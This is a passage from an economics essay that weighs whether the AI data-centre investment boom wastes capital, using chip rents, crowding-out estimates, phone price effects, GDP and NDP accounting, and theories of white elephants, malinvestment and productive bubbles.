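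For a single country, it matters who receives the rent. Suppose a British company buys the $5.6 billion of computers for a campus, and their services are worth $4.5 billion to British users after running costs. In the middle case, $2.4 billion of the price is rent and the resources cost $3.2 billion, so the world gains $1.3 billion. But Britain has paid foreigners $5.6 billion for services worth $4.5 billion, so it loses $1.1 billion. The loss would be smaller if British pension funds owned some of the suppliers' shares. Officials following the British government's rules would advise against this purchase, although it benefits the world.

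The United States is much better off because Nvidia is American. Of the $43 of rent in the middle case, nearly $40 goes to Nvidia and less than $4 to TSMC and the memory makers, of which only Micron is American. If Americans owned all of Nvidia, the country's cost for $100 of servers would be about $60, only slightly more than the world's. But foreigners hold some of Nvidia's shares. If they owned a third of the company, about $11 more would leave the country after tax, and the American cost would rise to a little over $70. These figures don't subtract the rent Americans receive when foreign companies buy Nvidia's chips.

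Carpinelli and her colleagues take a different approach and similarly find that only part of the value created in making AI hardware stays in the United States, because factories in Asia and elsewhere make most of the chips and assemble most of the servers. This manufacturing is a real cost wherever it happens, while rent paid to suppliers is a cost only to the country that pays it.

### When no more chips are available

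All of this assumes that suppliers make more chips when buyers want more, but recently they often could not. According to Epoch AI, advanced processors, packaging and high-bandwidth memory have all been in short supply since 2023, and packaging and memory were the main limits on production in 2025. TSMC controls nearly all of the packaging capacity, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory.

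Suppose the factories can make only 5 million chips this year at any price. Meta orders an extra 1,000 at $32,000 each and gets them by outbidding a smaller cloud company. The factories use no extra labour or silicon, but society gives up whatever the smaller company would have done with those chips. That company was willing to pay almost $32,000 for each, so its offer is the best available estimate of their value. Meta's purchase therefore costs society nearly the full $32 million, and subtracting Nvidia's profit would understate that cost.

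The offer is only an estimate. If the smaller company was as wrong about AI as Meta was, and would also have left the chips idle, society lost nothing from the change of owner. If Nvidia rationed scarce chips among its customers instead of selling them to the highest bidder, the company that went without might have valued them at more than the price.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to the build-out as a whole. If every AI company cancelled its orders, no outbid AI company would be waiting to buy the chips, so production would stop, and the engineers' time, materials and factories would be free for other uses. Adding up the full price of every purchase would therefore overstate the total cost, because it would count what AI companies lose when other AI companies outbid them, even though all 5 million chips went into AI data centres. Production cost, including research and a return on the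 factories, is the right starting point for the total, although a single purchase in a year of shortage should be counted at its full price.

Shortages also tend to ease. Nvidia has signed agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more of the base layers on which manufacturers mount chips, and high prices give other suppliers a reason to expand. Over several years, an extra order leads to extra production, and its cost to society falls from the price of the chip towards the cost of making it. High prices can also lead companies to spend real resources competing for the profits.

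Even for the whole build-out, the cost of memory needs correcting. A finished B200 has little use outside AI, but the factories that make its memory could supply phone makers instead. Nvidia pays $2,900 for the memory in a B200. If that memory would have been worth twice as much in phones, the true cost of the chip would be $2,900 higher, an increase equal to 9 per cent of the chip's price. That correction is substantial, but much smaller than Nvidia's operating profit on the chip, which is more than $20,000.

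## What the build-out takes from other uses, and what GDP shows

The estimate that at least $450 billion of this year's spending is a real cost assumes that the workers and materials would otherwise have been used elsewhere. Labour that would otherwise have been idle costs society very little, so the real cost depends on how much spare capacity the economy would have had without the build-out.

### Keynes's buried banknotes

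The best-known defence of useless spending is in John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Keynes imagined the Treasury filling old bottles with banknotes, burying them in disused coal mines, and leaving private firms to dig them up. The digging produces nothing, but in a country with mass unemployment, the diggers would spend their wages and the shops they bought from would hire people too. Keynes thought the country would probably end up a good deal richer. He added that building houses would be more sensible, but that digging up the banknotes would be better than doing nothing.

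Spending on data centres takes little from other uses only if the workers would otherwise be unemployed and the project does not use materials that other people need. Most of the money must also go to domestic workers, because buying a chip made in Taiwan does not employ an out-of-work American. And the central bank must let total spending rise. If it believes the economy is already producing all it can without higher inflation, it will respond to a surge in data-centre spending by raising interest rates until others spend less.

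The American economy of 2025 and 2026 meets few of these conditions. In November 2026 Goldman Sachs expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December and again in March 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sees Global Economic Growth Reaching 2.8% in 2027* (2026). Central banks rarely raise rates when many workers are idle. This evidence is ambiguous, because fear of fighting in the Middle East has pushed up fuel prices, which could also prompt a rate rise. But Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, judged in October that labour markets in rich countries still looked solid overall (Lichtenberg, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, 2026).

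Some economists would say that AI is raising the amount the economy can produce, so the extra output takes less from other uses. In *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), Simone Lenzu of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York warns that an overheating economy and one with growing capacity can look identical in the data for years. But Lenzu also finds that demand from AI has pushed up the prices of some inputs, including memory chips, so there was no idle supply of those inputs, at least.

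Construction comes closer to meeting Keynes's conditions. High mortgage rates have held back homebuilding, and spending on new factories has dropped as the effect of federal subsidies fades. Some of the people building data centres might otherwise have been short of work.

### What other spending fell

When a boom bids up the price of resources or credit, it displaces other spending, which economists call crowding out. In a note of 10 August 2026, the Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle tried to measure how much crowding out AI had caused. They estimated AI investment in the United States at nearly $600 billion for 2026, about 2 per cent of GDP. Goldman Sachs estimates the worldwide total at around $1 trillion.

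中金在线's *高盛研报：AI总投资近6000亿美元，拉动美国GDP约0.1个百分点* (2026) describes in detail how Goldman Sachs took the growth in each kind of AI spending and assumed or estimated what share of it replaced something else.

| What AI displaced in 2026 | Basis of the estimate | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' other technology | AI gradually replaces a quarter of what they were spending in 2022 | $20 billion |
| Customers' other technology | A fifth of a $60 billion rise in spending on AI services | $12 billion |
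| Other construction | A quarter of a $45 billion rise in AI construction | $11 billion |
| Other firms' investment | AI borrowing raises interest rates by 0.05 percentage points | $10 billion |
| **Total** | | **about $50 billion** |

The hyperscalers found much of the money by buying back fewer of their own shares, and they have been willing to borrow the rest, so they had little need to cut other projects. Their customers had to cut more from other spending. In a survey the note cites, companies said about two thirds of their AI spending came from cuts elsewhere. The amounts were small, since AI made up between 1 and 5 per cent of the technology budget at 89 per cent of the companies.

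Rindels and Mericle found little sign that data centres are crowding out other construction, although builders have a strong incentive to switch. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* reports that gross margins on data centres are more than twice those on other projects. Data centres account for half or more of all non-residential construction spending in a few states, but only 9 per cent of private non-residential construction nationally. Other building did not clearly fall when AI building rose. Construction wages grew just one percentage point faster than wages in general over the year, although electricians' pay rose more. To be cautious, the two economists still assumed that a quarter of the new AI construction displaced other activity.

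The $50 billion total is the extra displacement in 2026, so it should be compared with the growth in AI investment that year, not with the whole $600 billion. If American AI investment doubled, as the five hyperscalers' worldwide spending nearly did, about a sixth of the increase displaced other spending. The total also depends heavily on the two shares assumed to be a quarter each. Raising both to a half would bring it to about $85 billion.

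Even $85 billion is far below the real cost of more than $450 billion because the two figures measure different things. Rindels and Mericle looked for spending that fell in the United States. Most AI equipment comes from abroad, so much of the labour and factory time used to make it comes from Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico, and any goods those workers would otherwise have made are missing there. Americans pay for the equipment later, when foreigners spend the dollars they earned or collect the income on American assets they bought with them.

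Opportunity cost also includes projects that nobody started. Suppose a contractor finishes a subsidised factory and moves its crew straight to a data centre. No other project shrinks, so the statistics show no crowding out. But without the data centre, the contractor might have cut its prices to find work, and a developer might have built flats at the lower price. In that case, society gave up the flats for the data centre. If the crew would otherwise have sat idle, society gave up very little. The construction figures are consistent with both cases. Rindels and Mericle expect competition for builders to increase in a year or two, once factory construction has settled at a normal level, which would make the first case more plausible.

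The August estimate of AI's effect on borrowing costs may already be out of date. AI-related borrowing accounts for nearly a quarter of newly issued investment-grade bonds, the debt of the safest corporate borrowers. In August the premium that other such borrowers paid over government debt was still close to a record low, and Goldman estimated from its model that AI had raised rates by only 0.05 percentage points. By October long-term rates across rich countries were about a percentage point higher than early in the year, and Hatzius partly blamed "AI-linked borrowing", along with large government deficits. He estimated that the whole rise would reduce GDP by a cumulative 0.6 per cent if it lasted, but did not say how much of it was due to AI. If AI accounted for a fifth of the rise, and investment responded as it does in the August estimate, other firms would invest about $40 billion less,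 compared with $10 billion less in that estimate.

Low bond premiums are also poor evidence about small companies, which mostly borrow from banks. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued to a Senate committee in 2026 that AI was pulling capital away from other productive sectors. In her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, she pointed to manufacturers and small firms that were already scaling back their investment plans. Both groups also faced tariffs, so their cuts do not show how large AI's effect was.

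### A higher price or a lost phone

When AI makes something more expensive, the extra money paid by people who still buy it is largely a transfer to the sellers. The loss to society comes from people who stop buying. Likewise, when interest rates rise, the extra interest a borrower pays is income for the lender, and output falls only if the borrower cancels a project.

Real costs and transfers can be hard to separate in electricity bills. Neil Dutta, an economist at Renaissance Macro Research, said in August 2025 that bills were rising substantially in parts of the Midwest and Southeast where companies were building data centres, leaving households with less to spend. Ma (2025), in *Massive AI spending has a ‘crowding out’ effect*, adds that some utilities had raised their rates to pay for grid upgrades. Suppose a household's monthly bill rises from $150 to $165. If the power company's costs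 have not changed, the $15 is a transfer to its owners. If the $15 pays for a substation that only a data centre needs, it is a real cost of AI that local households pay and that is not included in the hyperscalers' capital expenditure. If the household turns off its air conditioning to save money, it also loses some comfort.

For phones, which compete with AI chips for scarce memory, there are enough figures to estimate the size of each part. IDC, a market research firm, expects phone shipments to fall by 14 per cent in 2026 and another 12.6 per cent in 2027, when it expects the average price to rise by 16.5 per cent to $682 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). That implies an average price of about $585 in 2026, up from about $455 in 2025, judging by IDC's August forecast (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7%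 Drop in 2026*). On these forecasts, the average price rises by about 29 per cent in 2026 and the number of phones shipped falls from roughly 1.27 billion to 1.09 billion.

The 86 per cent of original buyers who still buy a phone pay $130, or 29 per cent, more. Their extra payments total about $140 billion, or about 25 per cent (0.29 × 0.86) of total phone spending in 2025.

Estimating the loss on the phones that people no longer buy also requires an assumption about demand, here that it follows a straight line. The people who drop out lose anything from almost nothing, if a one-dollar price rise would have stopped them buying, to nearly $130, if they would have accepted almost the whole increase. With straight-line demand, they are spread evenly across that range, so their average loss is half the price rise. The total is ½ × 0.29 × 0.14, or about 2 per cent of the original spending, around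 $12 billion. More than nine tenths of what phone buyers lose is therefore a transfer, much of it to memory makers.

Both results depend on treating the change in the average price as a change in the price of a given phone, but it partly reflects a change in which phones are sold. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average rises when cheap models disappear, even if no price changes. In a market with 40 phones at $150 and 60 at $650, the average is $450. If half of the cheap phones disappear and the rest stay at the same price, the average rises 17 per cent to $525.

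The industry shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. If the price of a given phone rose by 15 per cent in 2026 instead of 29, the transfer would be 13 per cent of the original spending and the lost surplus 1 per cent. But the straight-line calculation may understate the loss to people who bought cheap phones. Someone who would have paid up to $300 for a $150 phone, and can no longer find one, loses $150 of surplus, which is more than the calculation's maximum of $130 per buyer. Buyers of cheap phones are mostly poor, so their loss would count for more under the British government's income weights.

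The figures for 2026 are still partly a forecast. In August IDC had expected shipments to fall by 16.7 per cent, and they fell by 22 per cent in the third quarter alone, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). The $12 billion estimate also leaves out computers and other devices that use memory. But even if AI caused the entire shortage, $12 billion would add less than 3 per cent to a real cost of $450 billion. Higher memory prices have moved a great deal of money from phone buyers to memory makers, but have destroyed much less value than the headlines about prices suggest.

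### Why GDP cannot show waste

Gross domestic product, or GDP, measures what a country produces in a year. Statisticians usually calculate it by adding up what people spend on the final products:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

GDP counts an investment at the price the buyer paid. A new data centre that never runs a program therefore adds as much to GDP in the year it is built as one that is full from the first day. Of the three useless $1 billion purchases described earlier, the scrubland adds only the lawyers' fees, because nobody produced any land. The data centre adds $1 billion, although it made society $1 billion poorer. The boxed chips add $1 billion to world output, half of which is the chip maker's economic rent. GDP includes both rent and real costs, because profits and wages are both income from production.

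Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because investment includes them but they were produced abroad. If the $8.2 billion campus contains $5.6 billion of imported computers, it adds $8.2 billion to American investment but only $2.6 billion to American GDP. A company that switched its existing budget from American equipment to foreign chips would reduce GDP. The Goldman note estimates that AI spending worth 2 per cent of GDP directly contributes only about 0.5 per cent of GDP in the official figures, because some of the spending goes to imports and the statistics treat some as a running cost.

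The failure does not show up in GDP later either. If the owner of the unused data centre admits after three years that it is worthless and writes off its remaining value, the company's reported profit falls, but GDP is unchanged because the write-off does not reduce production. National accountants record unexpected losses like this in a separate account of changes in wealth. GDP falls only if the loss leads the company to stop building or shareholders to spend less.

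### The argument over growth in 2025

Imports explain most of a long dispute over how much AI contributed to US economic growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Gizmodo reported that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39 per cent of third-quarter growth to AI-related investment. Hatzius's colleague Joseph Briggs put the effect on growth over the whole year at "basically zero".

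Furman's figure does not subtract imports. Hatzius argued that the purchase of a foreign server is added to GDP as investment and subtracted as an import. Wilkins, in *Goldman Sachs Researchers Make Startling Claim About AI’s Effects*, quotes him as saying that much of the investment "adds to Taiwanese GDP, and it adds to [South] Korean GDP".

Using the official accounts, Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy found that subtracting technology imports cut technology investment's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3. Over the first nine months it made up around a fifth of growth, and consumer spending added more in every quarter. This is the most useful of the estimates because it shows the figure before and after the correction. It covers all computers and software, so AI's contribution must be smaller and may well be close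 to Goldman's estimate of zero.

The percentages also make the two sides look further apart than they are. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 per cent in the first quarter and grew at 3.8 per cent in the second, an average of only 1.6 per cent. Furman's 92 per cent of that growth is about 1.5 percentage points, and in a year of faster growth the same investment would have accounted for a much smaller share.

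An estimate of zero probably understates what AI added to actual production. Carpinelli and her colleagues warn that the statistics may misclassify some AI servers as running costs. They may also miss part of the profit that an American designer earns on a chip made abroad, which ought to count as an American export. Making a similar correction for 2026, Goldman estimates that AI investment directly adds 0.1 percentage points to official growth, or 0.3 points once the missing investment and exports are included. The boom's wider effects, such as crowding out, higher electricity prices and spending by richer shareholders, slightly reduce that contribution. The two Chinese accounts of Goldman's note differ on the amount. 中金在线 gives a reduction to 0.1 points, while 财联社's *事关AI支出激增影响，高盛：多头和空头都判断错了* (2026) gives a reduction by 0.1 points.

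The same disagreement has continued into late 2026. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calculated in November that AI investment had supplied about 65 per cent of growth over the previous three quarters. But Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* (2026) acknowledges that this figure, like Furman's, does not subtract imports. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) compared technology investment with imports of computers and chips and found that the two roughly cancelled out in every quarter it examined except the second of 2026. According to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026), Goldman expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points to growth in 2027, or 0.6 if the figure includes investment in semiconductors, which official statistics undercount.

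None of these numbers is evidence for or against waste. If South Korean factories moved to Idaho and made the same memory chips with the same labour and materials, AI's contribution to American growth would jump, but the cost to the world and the usefulness of the data centres would stay the same. The official figures also leave out a large part of the cost. Semafor reports that Goldman's economists believe companies are spending about as much on software and reorganising work around AI as on hardware. Companies usually record this spending as an ordinary expense, but the staff time involved is a real cost, just as an electrician's time is.

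### What net domestic product adds

Net domestic product, or NDP, is GDP minus depreciation, the value that the country's buildings and equipment lose each year through wear and age. The difference matters for AI because so much of the money goes into chips with short lives. A company that owns $6 billion of servers and replaces a sixth of them every year spends $1 billion a year to maintain what it has. If the servers are made in America, that spending adds $1 billion a year to GDP and nothing to NDP. Carpinelli and her colleagues argue that data centres will likewise raise net income much less than gross income over a long period, because their owners have to replace the equipment so often.

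The difference is clearest over the whole life of an asset. The table compares two data centres, each built in the United States from American parts for $1 billion. One stands empty until it is worthless, while the other sells consumers services worth $1.5 billion after running costs.

| Total over the data centre's life | Added to GDP | Added to NDP |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | $1 billion | 0 |
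| Sells $1.5 billion of services | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

GDP counts a data centre when it is built and counts its services again as customers buy them. Net domestic product (NDP) removes this double counting by subtracting depreciation, so a data centre that stays empty adds a total of zero to NDP over its life.

NDP takes years to reach that zero because statisticians spread depreciation over an asset's normal life, whether or not anyone uses the asset. If data centres last ten years, the empty one still adds about $900 million to NDP in its first year. NDP also values services at what customers pay, which leaves out any benefit to users beyond the price. Even zero overstates the project's contribution, because the project took $1 billion of labour and materials from other uses. If the same people had built a hospital whose services were worth $1.5 billion, NDP would have been $1.5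 billion higher over the period, but statistical offices cannot record that forgone output.

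## Investors' losses and society's losses: defining wasted capital

A judgement about waste has to count the user surplus and the forgone output that GDP leaves out. Wasted capital is capital whose total benefit to society is worth less than the opportunity cost of the resources put into it. As before, let V be what a data centre's services are worth to users after running costs, and C the opportunity cost of the resources in it. Let H be any harm to outsiders that nobody pays for. The project wastes capital if

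V − H < C

and the amount wasted is C − (V − H). Even a busy data centre wastes capital if its services are worth $50 billion and the people who built it could have produced $60 billion worth of something else.

Economists who study poor countries call such projects white elephants. *White Elephants* (Robinson and Torvik, 2017) defines them as "investment projects with negative social surplus" and explains them as an inefficient way for politicians to redistribute wealth. This definition, like the one above, does not refer to profit.

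### A $100 billion ledger

Suppose investors pay $100 billion for a build-out that uses $60 billion of resources, so suppliers receive $40 billion more than their costs. The data centres then earn $50 billion after running costs, and users get services worth $20 billion more than they pay. All figures are present values, so future sums count for less than the same sums today. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, for example, earnings of $12.2 billion a year for five years have a present value of $50 billion.

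| Present value, $ billion | Investors | Suppliers | Users | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors pay suppliers | −100 | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppliers use up resources | 0 | −60 | 0 | −60 |
| Users pay for services, net of running costs | +50 | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| Users receive services, net of running costs | 0 | 0 | +70 | +70 |
| **Total** | **−50** | **+40** | **+20** | **+10** |

The investors have lost half their money, and society is $10 billion better off. The bottom row gives a general rule:

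society's gain = investors' gain + suppliers' rent + user surplus − harm to outsiders

A change in the last two items can turn society's gain into a loss without changing anything in the investors' accounts.

| $ billion | Investors | Suppliers | Users | Outsiders | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −50 | +40 | +20 | 0 | +10 |
| No user surplus | −50 | +40 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| User surplus, but $15 billion of harm | −50 | +40 | +20 | −15 | −5 |

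A newspaper would report the same $50 billion loss in every row, so write-downs and bankruptcies after a crash are not enough to establish whether the boom wasted capital.

Under this rule, the less rent suppliers earn, the more of the investors' loss is also a loss to society. If rent is $40 billion and outsiders aren't harmed, society gains as long as investors lose less than $40 billion, even if users get no surplus. But $40 billion is a high estimate. If rent were only 29 per cent of the price, the middle estimate for the model campus, the build-out would use $71 billion of resources to produce services worth $70 billion, and society would lose $1 billion.

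Carbon dioxide emissions are probably the largest harm to outsiders that is easy to estimate. At the model campus's prices, $100 billion buys about 2.4 gigawatts of data centres, which would use roughly 20 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If gas plants supplied all of it, they would emit about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If each tonne does $200 of damage, the harm would be $1.6 billion a year, or nearly $7 billion in present value over five years. That would offset most of society's $10 billion gain, and local air pollution and noise might offset the rest.

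The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) counts both the social costs of "energy-hungry data centers" and the disruption from any financial crisis that follows as part of what the boom will leave behind. A crisis could easily do more than $10 billion of harm, but the amount would depend on who had lent the money and very little on what the data centres were worth to their users.

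The ledger assumes that the $50 billion of earnings comes from providing something new. If the data centres merely take customers from a rival whose services were just as good, the rival's lost profit must be subtracted from society's total.

### Bad decisions and bad luck

Nobody knows in advance what the services will be worth. Suppose the same build-out has an even chance of producing services worth $130 billion or $10 billion. The average is $70 billion, which is more than the $60 billion of resources used, so a sensible planner who could learn nothing more would go ahead. If the services turned out to be worth only $10 billion, society would lose $50 billion, and that capital would be wasted even though the decision to build was a good one.

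The distinction matters for assigning blame and deciding what to change. Ganuza and Llobet (2017), in *The Simple Economics of White Elephants*, reserve the term "white elephant" for bad projects that somebody could have avoided by finding out more beforehand. They were writing about public works such as toll roads, where forecasts are often poor. In one sample they cite, first-year traffic averaged about 76 per cent of the forecast. But a disappointing road is a white elephant in their sense only if a study worth its cost would have revealed the problem.

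In the example, a perfect study would prevent a $50 billion loss half the time, so it would be worth up to $25 billion. Skipping a study that cost $5 billion would be a mistake, even if the project happened to succeed.

Ganuza and Llobet's main concern is that the builder may not want to find out beforehand whether the project will fail. Suppose the builder pays the project's whole cost and collects its whole value, except that somebody else covers any loss beyond $10 billion. Avoiding a failure then saves the builder only $10 billion, so the study is worth $5 billion to the builder but still $25 billion to society. Toll-road companies get this kind of protection by renegotiating their contracts when traffic is lower than expected. According to research that Ganuza and Llobet cite, 54.7 per cent of transport contracts in Latin America were renegotiated, mostly in the company's favour.

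AI companies have no such arrangement with taxpayers. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee the financing of data centres. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied the same day that there would be no federal bailout (Goswami 2026, *The AI Investment Cycle*). Private lenders bear part of the risk, but unlike taxpayers they can refuse to lend, or charge more to a borrower who has not done the research.

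AI poses a harder problem because no study could settle the main uncertainty, which is what future models will be able to do and how quickly people will use them. The nearest substitute for such a study is to build in stages. A company can secure the land and the grid connection first and order the chips once it knows more about demand. Since the chips are about two thirds of the price and lose their value fastest, waiting to buy them avoids much of the possible loss. A company that bought everything at once, when it would have lost little by waiting, would be making the kind of mistake Ganuza and Llobet describe. How much a company loses by waiting depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

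### Malinvestment

Economists of the Austrian school, which blames many recessions on cheap credit, use the word "malinvestment" for capital in a form that people turn out not to want and cannot easily put to another use. In *Prices and Production* (1931), Friedrich Hayek argued that when banks push interest rates too low, firms start long projects that the public's savings cannot support. He compared the result to islanders who use up their savings on a huge machine before they can finish it, and have to go back to producing food by hand.

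Hayek's mentor Ludwig von Mises listed five ways this can happen, in an essay now in the Mises Institute's *Epistemological Problems of Economics*. In two of them, the plant made sense when its owner built it, but then better methods or locations appeared, or something else in the market changed, such as demand for the product. In the other three, the plant was uneconomic from the start because it depended on government support that later ended, its owner guessed wrong, or inflation and cheap credit misled the owner.

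A data centre could fail in any of these ways, but cheap credit is a weak explanation for this boom. The hyperscalers borrowed only part of the money, and they have kept expanding while long-term interest rates rose. If the data centres turn out to be a mistake, the cause is more likely to be a wrong guess about demand or the arrival of much better chips.

Malinvestment and waste overlap but are not the same. AI chips have few uses besides AI, but that does no harm if people want the AI. Having few other uses matters when the plan fails, because it determines how much the owner can recover. A warehouse that nobody needed may become a furniture shop, so society loses less from the builder's mistake. The warehouse can still be a waste if the shop is worth less than the building cost to build.

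Mises pointed out that when equipment cannot be converted, capital can move to another industry only if the owner stops replacing what wears out and somebody else produces other equipment instead. AI capital is unusually mobile by that standard. A company with the wrong chips can stop replacing them and spend the money elsewhere within about six years, while a railway company that has built the wrong line is stuck with it for decades. This limits how long the mistake continues, but it does not recover the labour already spent making the chips.

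Mises also considered the common defence that a boom only builds things early. He agreed that many of the railways and power plants of past booms would have been built later anyway. But later plants would have used better technology, so the loss from building too soon was larger than optimists supposed. In the ledger, if users arrive three years later than planned, services that would have been worth $70 billion on time have a present value of only about $57 billion, at a discount rate of 7 per cent. Since the resources cost $60 billion, the delay alone turns society's $10 billion gain into a loss of about $3 billion. This also assumes that the equipment is still as good as new when the users arrive, which is roughly true of a railway embankment but not of a chip.

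Mises warned that accounts understate losses from failed investments, because companies with enough hidden reserves can conceal them even from their shareholders. Accounts can either understate or overstate the loss to society as a whole, because they record what investors lost but leave out both harm to outsiders and gains to suppliers and users.

### How much of the value investors capture

Evidence from past technology suggests that investors collect very little of what their projects are worth, so their returns are probably a poor guide to waste. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators captured about 2.2 per cent of the value of technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001, with nearly all the rest going to consumers. That figure covers only profit above a normal return on capital, so it doesn't mean that a data centre earning $50 billion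 must be giving its users a trillion dollars' worth of benefits.

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated the total benefit of research with a thought experiment. If the United States did no research and development for one year and then carried on as before, it would save its usual research spending, about 2.7 per cent of GDP. But every later advance would arrive a year late, so income per person would be about 1.8 per cent lower in every future year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that permanent loss is worth 0.018 ÷ 0.05, or 36 per cent of a year's GDP. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives about $13.30 of benefit for each dollar of research.

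The method has the advantage of counting failed projects as well as successes, and profits that one firm takes from another cancel out in the national total. Assuming a ten-year wait before research pays off lowers the estimated benefit to $8.10 per dollar.

For data centres, adjusting for the cost of equipment matters more. A better microprocessor is useless until somebody builds it and puts it in a machine, so the calculation should include the cost of the machines. Counting private investment beyond what replaces worn-out equipment as a cost, another 4 per cent of GDP, lowers the benefit to $5.30 per dollar. Counting all the investment needed to give each worker more capital lowers it to $4.00. Jones and Summers conclude that the benefit to society from buying equipment that uses new ideas may be much larger than the owners' profits.

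This supports the idea that some AI investment is worth more to society than to investors, but $4.00 would be a poor forecast for the next data centre. It is an average over decades that included the spread of the computer, and Jones and Summers acknowledge that the next dollar of spending may bring much less than the average. They also note that companies can invest too much in innovation when they copy one another's research or compete for the same customers. The figure is so high mainly because ideas last. A better algorithm can raise productivity long after the computer that produced it is scrap, while a chip used to answer customers' questions provides a service only while it works. The estimate therefore fits the computing that AI companies use for research better than the computing they sell.

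Low profits are also no evidence of large benefits to society. Investors can earn little because everyone copied their invention, or because they built a data centre that nobody needs.

Surveys of AI users give more direct evidence. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked representative samples of American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which tracks these answers in *What is generative AI worth?*, explains that they measure user surplus, the benefit people get beyond the price they pay. Someone who gives up a paid service also saves the subscription fee, so the payment they ask for only has to cover that surplus.

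The average was $98 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying it by the number of adult users, which grew from 98 million to 115 million, gives an annual user surplus in the United States of $116 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026, well above what AI companies earned there. In a presentation, Collis estimated that users received about 93 per cent of the gains in 2024, by comparing $97 billion of surplus with about $7 billion of revenue.

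These averages depend on a minority of enthusiasts. The median was $11.40 in 2026, less than a tenth of the average. In the demand curve that Collis presented, 44 per cent of users would have given up the tools for a month for a dollar, while 12 per cent would have refused $400. That 12 per cent accounts for at least $49 of an average of $98, so a few exaggerated answers from this group would change the total a great deal. Some answers may also include benefits that come at other people's expense. A student who would demand $400 to give up AI because all the other students have it is partly trying not to fall behind, and would need much less if everyone gave it up together.

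User surplus counts as a benefit of the new data centres only if they produced it, and many users would have been content with the old ones. Between the two surveys, the annual surplus rose by $56 billion. If the equipment that the five hyperscalers bought in 2025 caused the whole rise, and the rise lasted five years, it would be worth about $230 billion in present value, or $60 for every $100 they spent. If the equipment caused only a third of the rise, and better models and growing familiarity caused the rest, the figure would be $20 for every $100, the same as in the ledger. This is only a rough guess, especially as it leaves out users in other countries and any gains to businesses. But it suggests that $20 is a reasonable figure, and that user surplus is large enough to determine whether the spending is wasteful.

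### The case for productive bubbles

Some writers go further and argue that investors' losses help bring about the benefits. The economist Carlota Perez made the best-known version of this argument in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She argued that railways, electricity and the car each began with a speculative mania, in which investors paid for more than they could profitably use, and that after the crash the rest of the economy spent decades using what those investors had funded.

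Ben Thompson applies the argument to AI in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*. He calls the AI boom a bubble and says it will almost certainly end in a recession and many bankruptcies, but he is hopeful about what it will leave behind. His precedent is the optical fibre that telecom companies laid in the 1990s. Many of those companies went bankrupt, and internet companies used their cables very cheaply in the next decade.

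Thompson adds a second benefit from *Boom*, a book by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber. They argue that a bubble coordinates people who have never met. In the 1990s, internet providers made it more sensible to open an online shop, online shops made it more sensible to start a website funded by advertising, and free websites gave people a reason to pay for an internet connection. Each investment would have been riskier without the others. Hobart and Huber call this an inflection bubble, in which investors bet that the future will be very different, and distinguish it from bubbles like the one in subprime mortgages.

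Companies in such a boom also invent many things at once. In 1999, while competing with Netscape, Microsoft added a feature to its browser that could update part of a web page without reloading the rest. Programmers later used it to build office software that ran in a browser, which weakened Microsoft's dominance of computing. Google, founded in 1998, learned to run a large website on cheap, ordinary computers while most start-ups were buying expensive servers.

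All these benefits count toward V in the ledger, even if they arrive decades later and go to people who had no part in the original investment. A bubble is productive if these benefits raise V, minus any harm, above C. The $100 billion build-out is productive as first described, but would be wasteful without the user surplus.

Counting a low price after bankruptcy as a saving, as the fibre story does, can overstate the benefits. If a data centre's owner fails and a buyer pays a tenth of what it cost to build, the buyer's bargain is the old investors' loss, and the labour and materials have still been used. Thompson hopes that bankruptcies could end up "wiping away the cost of building new power", but a bankruptcy can only wipe away the debt. Society gains from the bankruptcy if the new owner charges less and people use more as a result. Even that gain may be small, since a heavily indebted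 owner also has good reason to cut prices when the alternative is idle equipment.

The inventions are harder to assess, because nobody can observe the same decade without a bubble. Other programmers would probably have found a way to update web pages before long, in which case the bubble brought the invention forward by a few years. Thompson cites virtual reality as evidence that such a head start matters. Meta spent heavily on it but no bubble formed, and he wonders whether a crowd of start-ups would have invented more. They might have, but it is just as likely that few people wanted to wear the headsets.

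### What would outlast an AI crash

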